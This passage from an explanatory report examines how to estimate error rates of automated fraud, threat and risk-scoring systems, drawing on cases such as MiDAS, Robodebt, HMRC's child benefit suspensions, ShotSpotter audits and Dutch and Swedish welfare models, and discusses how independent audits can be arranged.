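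The lawsuits covered fewer people still. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, but a time limit excluded anyone from whom it had first collected money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In another suit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two supervisors were not liable because no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. The court did not decide whether they were, so the ruling is not evidence that the flags were right.

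### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake as MiDAS. From 2015 the government used it to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The scheme took a person's income from tax office data, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone with irregular work could therefore receive a demand for money they didn't owe, and might need payslips from years earlier to disprove the debt.

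Many tribunal decisions rejected this averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government kept using it until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that year. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, The New Daily (2023) reports. It also reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

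*Accountability and justice*, which called for the Robodebt royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued under a later government, condemns the scheme and refers to more than 500,000 victims.

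The government cancelled all the averaged debts, so the cancellations show how many people the unlawful method affected, but not how many of them owed nothing. The method was unlawful because an average could not prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. Some people had probably still under-reported their income, and to find out how many, the government would have had to recalculate the debts from actual payslips.

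The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay whole years of childcare benefit over small paperwork errors, and treated many of them as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff also investigated all the parents who used certain childcare agencies, so the model did not select all the victims.

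Dutch parents appealed, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the rule that a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small fault. A low reversal rate in those years would have shown only that the judges and the tax authority applied the same rule. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a damning parliamentary inquiry. The state offered €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. The number of payments is not a count of wrong flags, because parents had to come forward, and those who had made a real but minor mistake could also qualify.

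Gilman, who discusses the Dutch affair alongside MiDAS and Robodebt, argues that individual hearings cannot deal with harm on this scale. The Australian experience supports this argument, since the method stayed in use after tribunals ruled against it. But even a few reversals can help an evaluator if they all have the same cause. Once a tribunal has rejected averaging, the evaluator can count every other case that relied on it.

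### Child benefit and flights that nobody took

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), generally pays child benefit only to people who live in the country. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office compared the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants with airline data and sent HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed from this list anyone whose payroll records showed they were still working in the UK. It then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants and judged 61% of them ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

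When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the initial payroll check because its temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. The travel data also unintentionally covered five years instead of one. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The travel data recorded intended journeys, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left the country for good. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Irish Republic could also appear to still be abroad.

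Claimants' calls, press reports and complaints from members of Parliament revealed the errors in October. HMRC stopped opening cases, apologised and brought back a simpler payroll check. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC had said it was "confident" it had suspended the majority correctly. Its figures then changed repeatedly.

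| Date of figure | Share of suspended claimants said to be eligible |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | 63% |
| January 2026 | At least 71% |
| March 2026 | About 60% |
| April 2026 | 59%, with 38% ineligible and 3% still open |

The first figure comes from a minister's written answer, which put the number of eligible claimants at 14,994 (Laleye, 2025, *HMRC warning*). By then HMRC had found only 1,019 people ineligible and still had 7,781 cases open, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. An evaluator who looked only at finished cases would have concluded that 94% of the suspensions were wrong. That estimate would have been too high because HMRC finished eligible cases sooner, completing 93% of them by the end of December but only 10% of the ineligible ones.

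Counting the open cases as unknown would have given a range of 63% to 96%, but the latest figure is below 63%. HMRC must have reversed its decisions on roughly 1,000 people or counted them differently. A range calculated this way is reliable only if the results of closed cases don't change later.

The 59% may be too high or too low. HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so it may have cleared some who did not. But it also stopped payments to people who never replied, and some of them may have been eligible. In the pilot, about 14% of those judged ineligible later won on appeal. If the same proportion did so here, the share wrongly suspended would rise to about 64%.

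The National Audit Office said in a press release that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning, but 59% of 23,794 is about 14,000. The smaller figure probably leaves out the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored automatically after the payroll check. An evaluator should count them, because they had lost their payments too.

### What a check costs the person checked

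Agencies often reply that a flag only starts a check and is not a decision. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. This is a good reply if the check has no effect on the claimant, as when an official looks at payroll records and closes the case. It is a poor reply for MiDAS, where a flag became a finding of fraud if the claimant did not respond within ten days.

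HMRC suspended payments before it asked any questions. It then asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would lose about £450 over a ten-week suspension. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. This low figure is weak evidence that the suspensions did little harm, because people had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated.

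HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check back in place, and now gives people a month to reply before it suspends anything. That makes each wrong flag less harmful even if the software produces as many as before.

Housing benefit checks did not begin with a suspension, but more than 200,000 people still faced a needless investigation. About two-thirds of the claims that a DWP system flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which used official figures released under freedom of information law. As with child benefit, the system was less precise in wider use than in its pilot, where two in three high-risk cases had been paid the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*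 (2024).

The campaign group puts the public money wasted on these checks at about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 per person. That leaves out the claimants' own time and worry. An evaluator can estimate the burden on honest people from the precision:

honest people checked per correct flag = (1 − precision) / precision

Housing benefit checks involve about two honest claimants for every fraud found, and the invented agency's checks, with a precision of 20%, involve four. If each check takes an honest claimant five hours, the agency takes 20 hours of honest people's time for every fraud it finds. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the frauds and on how well random checks or a simpler rule would do.

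### Choosing between the records

| Record | Whom it covers | What to find out before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-review | Nearly everyone accused in a given period | Who reviewed the cases, and what they did when evidence was missing |
| Appeals | People who challenged the decision | How many received a clear notice and could get legal help |
| Refunds | People who had already paid | How many wrongly accused people had paid nothing |
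| Settlement or ruling | People with a valid legal claim | Whom the time limits excluded, and whether the court ruled on facts or procedure |

A full re-review comes closest to a census, so Michigan's 70% and HMRC's 59% are much better estimates than any appeal rate. If the re-review is incomplete, the evaluator should know the order in which staff took the cases. Both Michigan's 93% and the 94% of child benefit cases finished by November came from the cases that staff dealt with first.

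An evaluator can learn even less about an error rate from the size of a settlement, because the size depends on the law, the sums taken from each person and how the two sides bargained. The documents that come out in a lawsuit are more useful. In the MiDAS case, for example, discovery showed which notices the agency had sent to the four remaining claimants. An evaluator could use such records to judge how many people had a real chance to appeal.

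If an agency refuses a full re-review, checking a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed can provide most of the same information. In the example of 10,000 decisions, suppose reviewers re-examined 200 of the 9,000 unappealed decisions and found 60 wrong. The estimated share of wrong decisions among all 10,000 would be 34%, with an interval of about 28% to 40%. Without the sample, the possible range would be 7% to 97%.

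## Judging threat warnings when the response may prevent the event

A wrongly accused claimant can prove years later what they earned, because the accusation did not change it. A warning of a future attack is harder to check, because police may act on it and stop the attack. If they do, the warning was correct, but the records contain a warning and no attack, as they would after a false alarm.

Suppose software issues 100 warnings, and 10 of them would have been followed by an attack if nobody had acted. Police respond to all 100 and stop eight attacks. The evaluator sees two attacks after 100 warnings, an apparent precision of 2%, although the true precision is 10%:

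apparent precision = true precision × (1 − share of attacks stopped)

2% = 10% × (1 − 0.80)

When police prevent more attacks, the software that warned of them appears less accurate. Suppose it correctly warns of ten planned attacks and police stop eight, so that only two appear in the records. If police had stopped all ten, its apparent precision would be zero. Apparent recall also falls. If five more attacks occurred without warning, the software warned of 10 of 15, or 67%, but the records show only 2 of 7, or 29%.

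The deployer can make the opposite mistake by counting every warning not followed by an attack as a success. It would then claim 98 prevented attacks instead of eight, and false alarms would never count against the software. If the evaluator knows only that two attacks followed 100 warnings, the true precision could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, assuming the response never provokes an attack. If other evidence shows that the response stops 50–90% of attacks, the range narrows to 4–20%.

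### Responses that create their own confirmation

A response can also make a bad warning look good. If police search everyone the software flags and hardly anyone else, most of the offences they find will be among flagged people, even if the software chose them at random. Comparing the two groups by offences found per search, rather than per person, would expose this.

Something similar can happen with ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes officers who responded to an alert of a single shot and stopped a man walking out from the side of a building. They found an open can of alcohol and suspected crack cocaine, and arrested him. An evaluator who counted any arrest as confirmation would score that alert as correct.

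The inspector general counted only outcomes that were probably gun crimes, which is a much better measure. But more than 1,000 of those 4,556 outcomes involved unlawful use or possession of a gun. In one case, officers on their way to an alert stopped a speeding car and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. Finding the pistol does not prove that anyone had fired it.

Alerts can also lead to stops unrelated to any particular shot. The inspector general's staff read 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but were not filed under any alert's number. In 10 of them, officers gave the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. Only one of the 10 led to an arrest. False alerts raise that frequency as much as true ones do, so they could lead to more stops, which could in turn lead to more recorded crime.

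### Software that changes its own data

Researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes the people or events it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, uses the term outcome performativity for cases in which the outcome changes but the recorded features do not. A prevented attack is an example.

Because of performativity, software retrained on recent records can learn correctly from its data and still be wrong as soon as the police act on its prediction. Suppose a building has a 10% yearly risk of attack without guards and 2% with them, and the software issues a warning whenever it predicts a risk above 5%. It first predicts 10%, so the police post guards. The next records show a risk of 2%, so the retrained software issues no warning and the guards leave. The risk then returns to 10%, and the cycle repeats.

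Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, which is the best one for the data that its own use produces. One condition is that the population reacts only weakly to changes in the model. They also assumed that the developer sees every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when the developer sees outcomes only for some cases, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts.

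They proved that retraining on the observed outcomes alone can end as far from the stable model as the range of permitted models allows. This can happen even if the model has no effect on anyone's behaviour. In their example, every applicant would repay, but 90% are of a type the bank rejects. The model can vary only in how strongly it favours the other type. Trained on full records, it would favour neither. But the bank observes outcomes only for the accepted 10%, all of whom repay, so retraining makes the model favour their type as strongly as the permitted range allows.

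The proposed remedy is to give each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment rates and train the model against the worst case in that range. This limits how far the model can be from the stable one, and the limit is tighter when the bank rejects fewer people or can justify narrower ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method's results were close to those of a model trained on every outcome. A doubly robust method did very badly, possibly because the bank never lent to anyone below its threshold.

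The method needs a limit on how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, and the bank cannot learn that limit from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it by accepting a few applicants at random. A police force that retrains its software only on the people it investigated has the same problem and could also add some randomly chosen cases.

### Measuring what would have happened

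The most direct solution is to withhold the response from some warnings at random. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings of vandalism and sends a patrol to a random half of them. If vandalism follows 50 of the 500 warnings without a patrol and 10 of the 500 with a patrol, the warnings have a precision of 10%, give or take 2.6 percentage points, and patrols prevent about 80% of incidents.

An agency should not ignore a specific death threat for the sake of an experiment. But many agencies receive more warnings than they can answer, so some go unanswered, and choosing among the less serious cases by lottery does little extra harm. An agency can also give everyone the usual response and randomly assign only an additional measure. Delaying a response is less drastic than withholding it, but it is informative only if the event would probably have happened during the delay.

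If the agency responds only above a certain score, the evaluator can compare people just above and just below it. Spain's VioGén system rates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again, and the police use the rating to decide how much protection she gets. Suppose police using a similar system protect only women who score 70 or more. Of 1,000 women who score 68 or 69, 60 are attacked again, and of 1,000 who score 70 or 71, 20 are. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 6% of the women who scored 70 or 71 would have been attacked again without protection, so protection prevents about 40 attacks per 1,000 women, give or take about 17.

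This comparison fails if officers raise some scores so that a frightened woman reaches the threshold. An unusual number of scores at exactly 70 would suggest this. The result also applies only near the threshold and cannot show how accurate the highest scores are.

Deaths after a low rating are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Suppose a system rates 90,000 women as low risk and 10,000 as high risk, and 10 women in each group are killed. Women with a high rating were nine times as likely to be killed, even though they had more protection. But the system would look inaccurate to someone who knew only that half of the victims had a low rating.

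Before launch, an agency can run the software silently, recording each warning without showing it to anyone who could act on it. An evaluator later checks what happened. Existing police work continues during the trial, so the result reflects the risk under current practice rather than the risk without police. Someone outside the trial should be able to release a warning to those who can act on it if the software finds a clear threat to life. The agency should also repeat the test after big changes, because people may behave differently once they know about the software.

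Separating detection from forecasting also helps. Some schools use software that scans pupils' accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. Detection means distinguishing a real threat from a joke or a short story, and the school's response does not change which of these the pupil wrote. Forecasting whether the pupil would attack someone is harder to check, because the response may prevent the attack. If staff find that 40 of 100 alerts concerned real threats, detection had a precision of 40%, but the share of pupils who would have carried out an attack could be far lower. A school that counts every conversation with a counsellor as a confirmed alert measures neither the precision of detection nor the share of pupils who would have attacked.

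### One attacker in a million

Forecasts of very rare events produce mostly false alarms, even when the software is very accurate. Suppose one air traveller in a million is planning an attack, and a test classifies both attackers and innocent travellers correctly 99% of the time. Among a million travellers, it will probably flag the one attacker, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are attackers, is therefore about 0.01%.

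A second, equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to the first's would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. If both tests relied on the same booking data, the second would probably repeat many of the first's mistakes. The whole process would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million to flag only one innocent person per attacker.

Searches can hide a test's low precision by uncovering unrelated offences. Suppose an airport screens 30 million travellers a year with the first test and searches the 300,000 people it flags. If 1% of all travellers carry something illegal, such as drugs, the searches will uncover about 3,000 offences. The airport could report that 1% of the people flagged were committing an offence, 100 times the share who were attackers, but searching 300,000 travellers at random would have uncovered about as many offences.

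Police in EU countries compare air passengers' booking data with police databases and with preset risk criteria. An evaluator should assess the two kinds of match separately. A match with a wanted person's record is a detection that officers can check against a passport, whereas a match with risk criteria is a forecast or a suspicion. Arrests of wanted people are not evidence that the risk criteria work.

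### What counts as a confirmed gunshot

A gunshot alert concerns something that has already happened, so the police response cannot prevent it. The alert can still be hard to judge because a shot may leave no evidence. ShotSpotter's software picks out suspicious sounds, a company employee listens to them, usually for less than a minute, and the police then go to the scene.

In Chicago, police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. The Chicago Office of Inspector General treated an alert as linked to a gun crime if the immediate response produced enough evidence to record one. That happened 4,556 times, or 9.1% of all alerts. The report's summary gives the 9.1% figure alongside the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome, but 4,556 is 10.9% of those. Depending on how many of the other 8,346 alerts were linked to a gun crime, the share for all alerts could be anywhere from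 9.1% to 25.7%.

The manufacturer, SoundThinking, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that officers often find nothing after a real shooting, because the gunman may have picked up the cartridge cases and witnesses may have left. This is a good objection to calling the other 90% of alerts false. But the company also argues that an alert is "itself, digital evidence that gunfire occurred". An evaluator who accepted the alert as proof would have to count every alert as correct.

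SoundThinking reports a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, which SoundThinking commissioned, found an accuracy of 97.69%, but it relied on clients to report possible errors, so an alert counts as correct if officers find nothing and don't report an error. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company has largely skipped the validation tests and error analysis that such claims require.

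The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives results for June 2023 that separate alerts police judged false from those they could not confirm or rule out.

| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by a weapon, ballistic evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call | 122 | 13% |
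| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

If the settled cases are right, between 13% and 95% of the alerts were gunfire. Even the 13% is uncertain, because a false alert may have been confirmed by a 911 caller who mistook a firecracker for a gun. The 5% that police judged unfounded is already ten times the company's 0.5%, although the company's figure covers all its clients and may use a different denominator.

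The police department replied that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but it does not track those confirmations. SoundThinking (2024) added that revolvers do not eject cartridge cases and that 75% to 80% of shootings go unreported to 911. The auditors found no 911 call for 27% of the confirmed shootings, a much smaller share, but this does not refute the company's figure. A 911 call was one way to confirm a shooting, so unreported shootings were less likely to be counted.

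The city's contract used a very different measure, with a target of 90%:

performance = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the score was 105 / (105 + 25 + 5), or 78%. Every alert counts as a success, so another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90%. If a fifth of the 105 alerts were confirmed shootings, as in the best month the auditors examined for the whole city, the system detected about 21 of 51 known shootings (21 + 25 + 5), or 41%.

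Critics can misuse the same data. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the New York City comptroller says that officers were sent to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. That figure counts every unconfirmed alert as false.

The recordings could settle much of this. SoundThinking has published some from unconfirmed alerts and says anyone can hear the gunshots, but it chose which ones to publish. A city could draw 300 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts at random and have outside specialists listen to them, mixed with recordings of known shots and fireworks. If the specialists heard gunfire in 210 of the 300, or 70%, about 70% of all 940 alerts would have been correct, before correcting for the specialists' mistakes.

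### Faster police and the effect on crime

Correct alerts do not necessarily reduce crime. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime* describes research on Chicago and Kansas City that found police learned of shots and arrived sooner, but gun violence did not fall. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* reports that a pilot in Durham, North Carolina, which ended in December 2023, more than doubled the number of gunshot notifications and cut the median response time by 1.2 minutes. The researchers could not tell whether the pilot affected gun violence. Some of the additional notifications may also have been false, so the increase does not establish that more shootings were detected.

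Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to the most urgent calls then became 4.2 minutes faster on average in the areas that had lost them. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects, among other things, that the analysis did not account for the seasons. The researcher, Robert Vargas, defended his methods but told a council committee that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). A comparison over the same months with areas that never had sensors would be more convincing.

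In February 2025, New York's comptroller refused to register the renewal of the city's ShotSpotter contract on procedural grounds, not because of the audit. By March the police had renewed the contract for three years at about $21.8 million, according to *NYPD renews ShotSpotter contract for three years* (Payne, 2025).

Chicago may soon have gunshot sensors again. On 18 November 2026, its council set a deadline of 30 days for the city's head of purchasing, who must by then either choose a company to supply a new system or say why the choice is late, according to *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026). If the city buys one, it could send alerts to officers only on randomly chosen days for the first few months, while still recording alerts on the other days. It could then compare how quickly ambulances reached people who had been shot on days when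 officers received alerts and days when they did not.

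## Arranging an audit the deploying institution does not control

Chicago's inspector general and New York's comptroller could challenge SoundThinking's figures because both had a right to see police records. An outsider without that right may know how to estimate an error rate but have no data. An auditor therefore has to establish early which records the deployer will hand over, and decide what to do about the rest.

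### What to ask for

| Request | Use | What remains possible if the deployer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every case in a fixed period, flagged or not | Drawing random samples | A list of flags alone is enough to estimate precision, but not recall |
| Scores of the unflagged cases | Concentrating checks on near misses | A plain random sample still works, but the invented agency would need about 2,500 checks instead of 1,000 |
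| Model versions and thresholds, with dates | Separate error rates for each version | An average over the whole period |
| Reviewers' verdicts, notes and reasons for skipping cases | Reweighting, and finding out whether reviewers had seen the flag | Totals of flags, investigations and frauds found give worst-case limits, which are 18% to 58% for the agency's precision |
| Power to order fresh investigations | Learning the truth about cases nobody checked | Limits based on existing verdicts, and consistency checks if the auditor can run the software |

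Dates are easy to overlook. If the agency lowered its threshold in July, precision for the whole year would probably overstate the precision of the version now in use.

The auditor also has to check that the list is complete. If 50 people can prove from their own letters that the agency flagged them, the auditor can look for them on the list. If the agency had removed a tenth of its flags at random, the chance of finding all 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

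Some deployers offer to let an auditor send test cases to the software and read its answers, but nothing more. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also see the model's internal workings, code, training data and documentation, and the developer's own test results. To estimate an error rate, an auditor needs the records of real cases even more than the model, because a full copy of the agency's software would not show which claimants were honest.

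### Who can carry out the audit

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office or inspector general | Legal right to government records | Strong for most audit offices; an inspector general usually works inside the institution | Usually, with secret parts removed |
| Regulator | Legal powers within its remit, sometimes including code | Depends on who appoints and funds it | Usually |
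| Court-appointed expert | Whatever the judge orders | Answers to the court | Often restricted by a confidentiality order |
| Journalists and researchers | Leaks and information requests | Strong | Broad, within privacy and secrecy law |
| Affected people who pool their records | Their own files | Strong, but they have a stake in the result | Broad for their own files |

An auditor with good access may still not estimate an error rate, because the audit may have a different purpose. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, was checking progress on the civilian harm plan.

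People who pool their records can prove only a minimum error rate. If 280 of the agency's 5,000 flagged claimants show that they were honest, at least 5.6% of the flags were wrong. Their files may be more useful for finding a shared cause of the errors, such as averaged wages, which an auditor with better access can then look for in every case.

It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. SoundThinking, for example, commissioned the audit of its own accuracy. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concludes that audits are unlikely to hold deployers to account unless governments also design the institutions around them. There is good evidence for this from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone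 and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which some auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and had their readings checked by repeat measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

### Official audits in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's public spending auditor, listed basic requirements for government algorithms in 2021 and then tested nine algorithms against them. Three met all the requirements, according to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly, because it had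 outsourced the work.

The audit shows which deployers could not have known their own error rates, but three out of nine is not itself an error rate. An agency could document its software, restrict access to it and test it for bias, and still send investigators to thousands of honest people. The figure is also not an estimate for the whole government, because the court deliberately chose algorithms with a large impact or a high risk.

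The Netherlands Court of Audit can recommend changes but depends on ministers to make them. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), it called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that only 5% of the government's AI systems were in the public Algorithm Register, and outsiders can't request the records of a system they don't know exists.

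For *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security read the source code of OXREC, which probation officers use more than 43,500 times a year to predict whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. The inspectors found that someone had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. The code also contained a wrong number for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. The version history showed that both mistakes dated from OXREC's introduction in 2018. OXREC's formula is public, so an outsider with query access could have discovered that its answers were wrong, but not how long they had been wrong.

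To measure the effect, the inspectors ran the correct and the faulty calculation on all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs. For reoffending of any kind, the two gave different risk categories in 21% of combinations, and the faulty version was usually too low. This figure does not measure the share of real people given a wrong category, because the simulation counts rare combinations as heavily as common ones. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), nevertheless says the risk was wrong in about a quarter of recommendations. Rerunning the correct formula on a random sample of real files would give an estimate of the share of people affected.

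Even that figure would only compare OXREC with its design. In a Dutch validation study, the correctly calculated score had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 among the Swedish prisoners whose data Oxford researchers had used to build it. The formula could therefore be applied correctly and still put a person in the wrong category. The probation service announced that it would temporarily stop using OXREC.

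### Rotterdam and Sweden

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has audited welfare systems in several European countries with very different access to each.

Journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare software could not calculate its error rate, because they never learned which of the people flagged had broken the rules. The city had used the software since 2017 to choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Through information requests, the journalists obtained the code, the training data and the model itself, which used 315 inputs, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). They could change one input at a time and see how the score changed. *Rotterdam risk score*, a page on the project, notes that scores differed by gender and language skill.

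Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parents for checks on a benefit paid to those who stay at home with a sick child. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the agency for three years turned down nearly every request for information, and even refused to supply figures it had already printed in its annual reports. The journalists then asked the agency's supervisory body for the data behind its 2018 criticism of the model, and received them.

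The file held the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The random cases made the audit possible. They showed that women made no more mistakes in their applications than men, although the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. With only the flagged cases, the agency could have replied that the model selected women more often because they made more mistakes. Lighthouse Reports also used the random cases to estimate how many men and women had made no mistake. Among these people, it found that the model was over 1.7 times as likely to wrongly flag a woman as a man.

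The model would have passed the agency's own fairness test. In one step of the test, a model failed only if a group's share of the people selected was less than half or more than double its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have selected 22% men and 78% women without failing this step.

The journalists had no access to the model, so they could not find out why it selected more women, and their data were seven years old when they published. Their argument about fraud itself is less convincing. They point out that few of the agency's fraud allegations end in a conviction, but DWP's warning against comparing fraud estimates with convictions applies here too. They object more convincingly that the agency counted any application with at least two wrongly paid days as fraud, without checking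 intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud. With a four-day limit, about 6% would have.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 after reading the journalists' work. The agency stopped using the model that summer, and IMY closed the case in November because there was no longer anything to inspect, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). It made no finding about the model. A deployer can end an inquiry by switching the system off, so an auditor should ask at the start for an order to preserve the model and its records.

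### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam was much more open and gave Lighthouse Reports its model's code and documentation at the first request. The city wanted the model to send fewer welfare applicants to investigators while finding more applications that deserved investigation. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only the totals.

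The totals for the first version of the model show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city chose to equalise the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave different weights to Western and non-Western applicants in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared.

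City staff judged about half the applicants in the data behind these figures to be worth investigating. Before the model, caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If only 7% of applicants were actually worth investigating, and the model's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, about 89% of its flags on Dutch applicants would have been wrong instead of 40%.

The city used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved it in late November.

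Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for the real population, but has no clear explanation for the reversed bias. Chance may have played some part, since the pilot lasted only three months. The city had replaced the old process completely, so it had no current caseworker decisions to compare with the model's. It could have avoided this by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

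The journalists had to trust Amsterdam to run the audit's tests honestly. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results did not match its published bias report. An auditor in this position should ask the city to save the exact data and model version before testing, and then trace a few dozen randomly chosen records back to the original files. The Amsterdam arrangement still produced more than the journalists' access in Rotterdam or Sweden, without publishing anyone's private details.

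### The case for secrecy

Deployers usually give three reasons for refusing access. Fraudsters could learn how to avoid being flagged, an enemy or suspect could identify an informant, and the files contain private information about people who may have done nothing wrong.

The first reason is strongest for thresholds and inputs. If claimants knew that the invented agency's software ignored cash businesses, some would claim to run one. The reason is much weaker for overall error rates. The Swedish agency told Computer Weekly that revealing how its system worked could help people avoid detection, but it also withheld its fairness results, even though people cannot change their sex or country of birth to escape a check. An agency can also make gaming less rewarding by choosing some of its checks at random. The Dutch regulator's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends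 random sampling to reduce the risks of profiling, and the same sample would provide an error rate.

Protecting informants and private files justifies restricting who reads the records. A full audit can use the same compromises suggested earlier for random checks of targets, such as using cleared reviewers and publishing only totals, if the targeting unit does not choose the auditors. If the army delays publication, it should set the date in advance, or an embarrassing result may stay secret indefinitely.

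A sampling plan that both sides commit to in advance protects them from each other:

1. The deployer freezes its list of cases and publishes a hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the list.
2. The auditor publishes the sample size, the definition of an error, the treatment of unsettled cases and the date of publication.
3. Both wait for a number that neither can control, such as the next national lottery draw, and use it to select the cases.
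4. Cleared investigators examine those cases, and the auditor publishes the agreed figures whatever they are.

Neither the deployer nor the auditor can choose cases to make the results look better or worse. The first three steps reveal nothing about any individual.

### What the law requires

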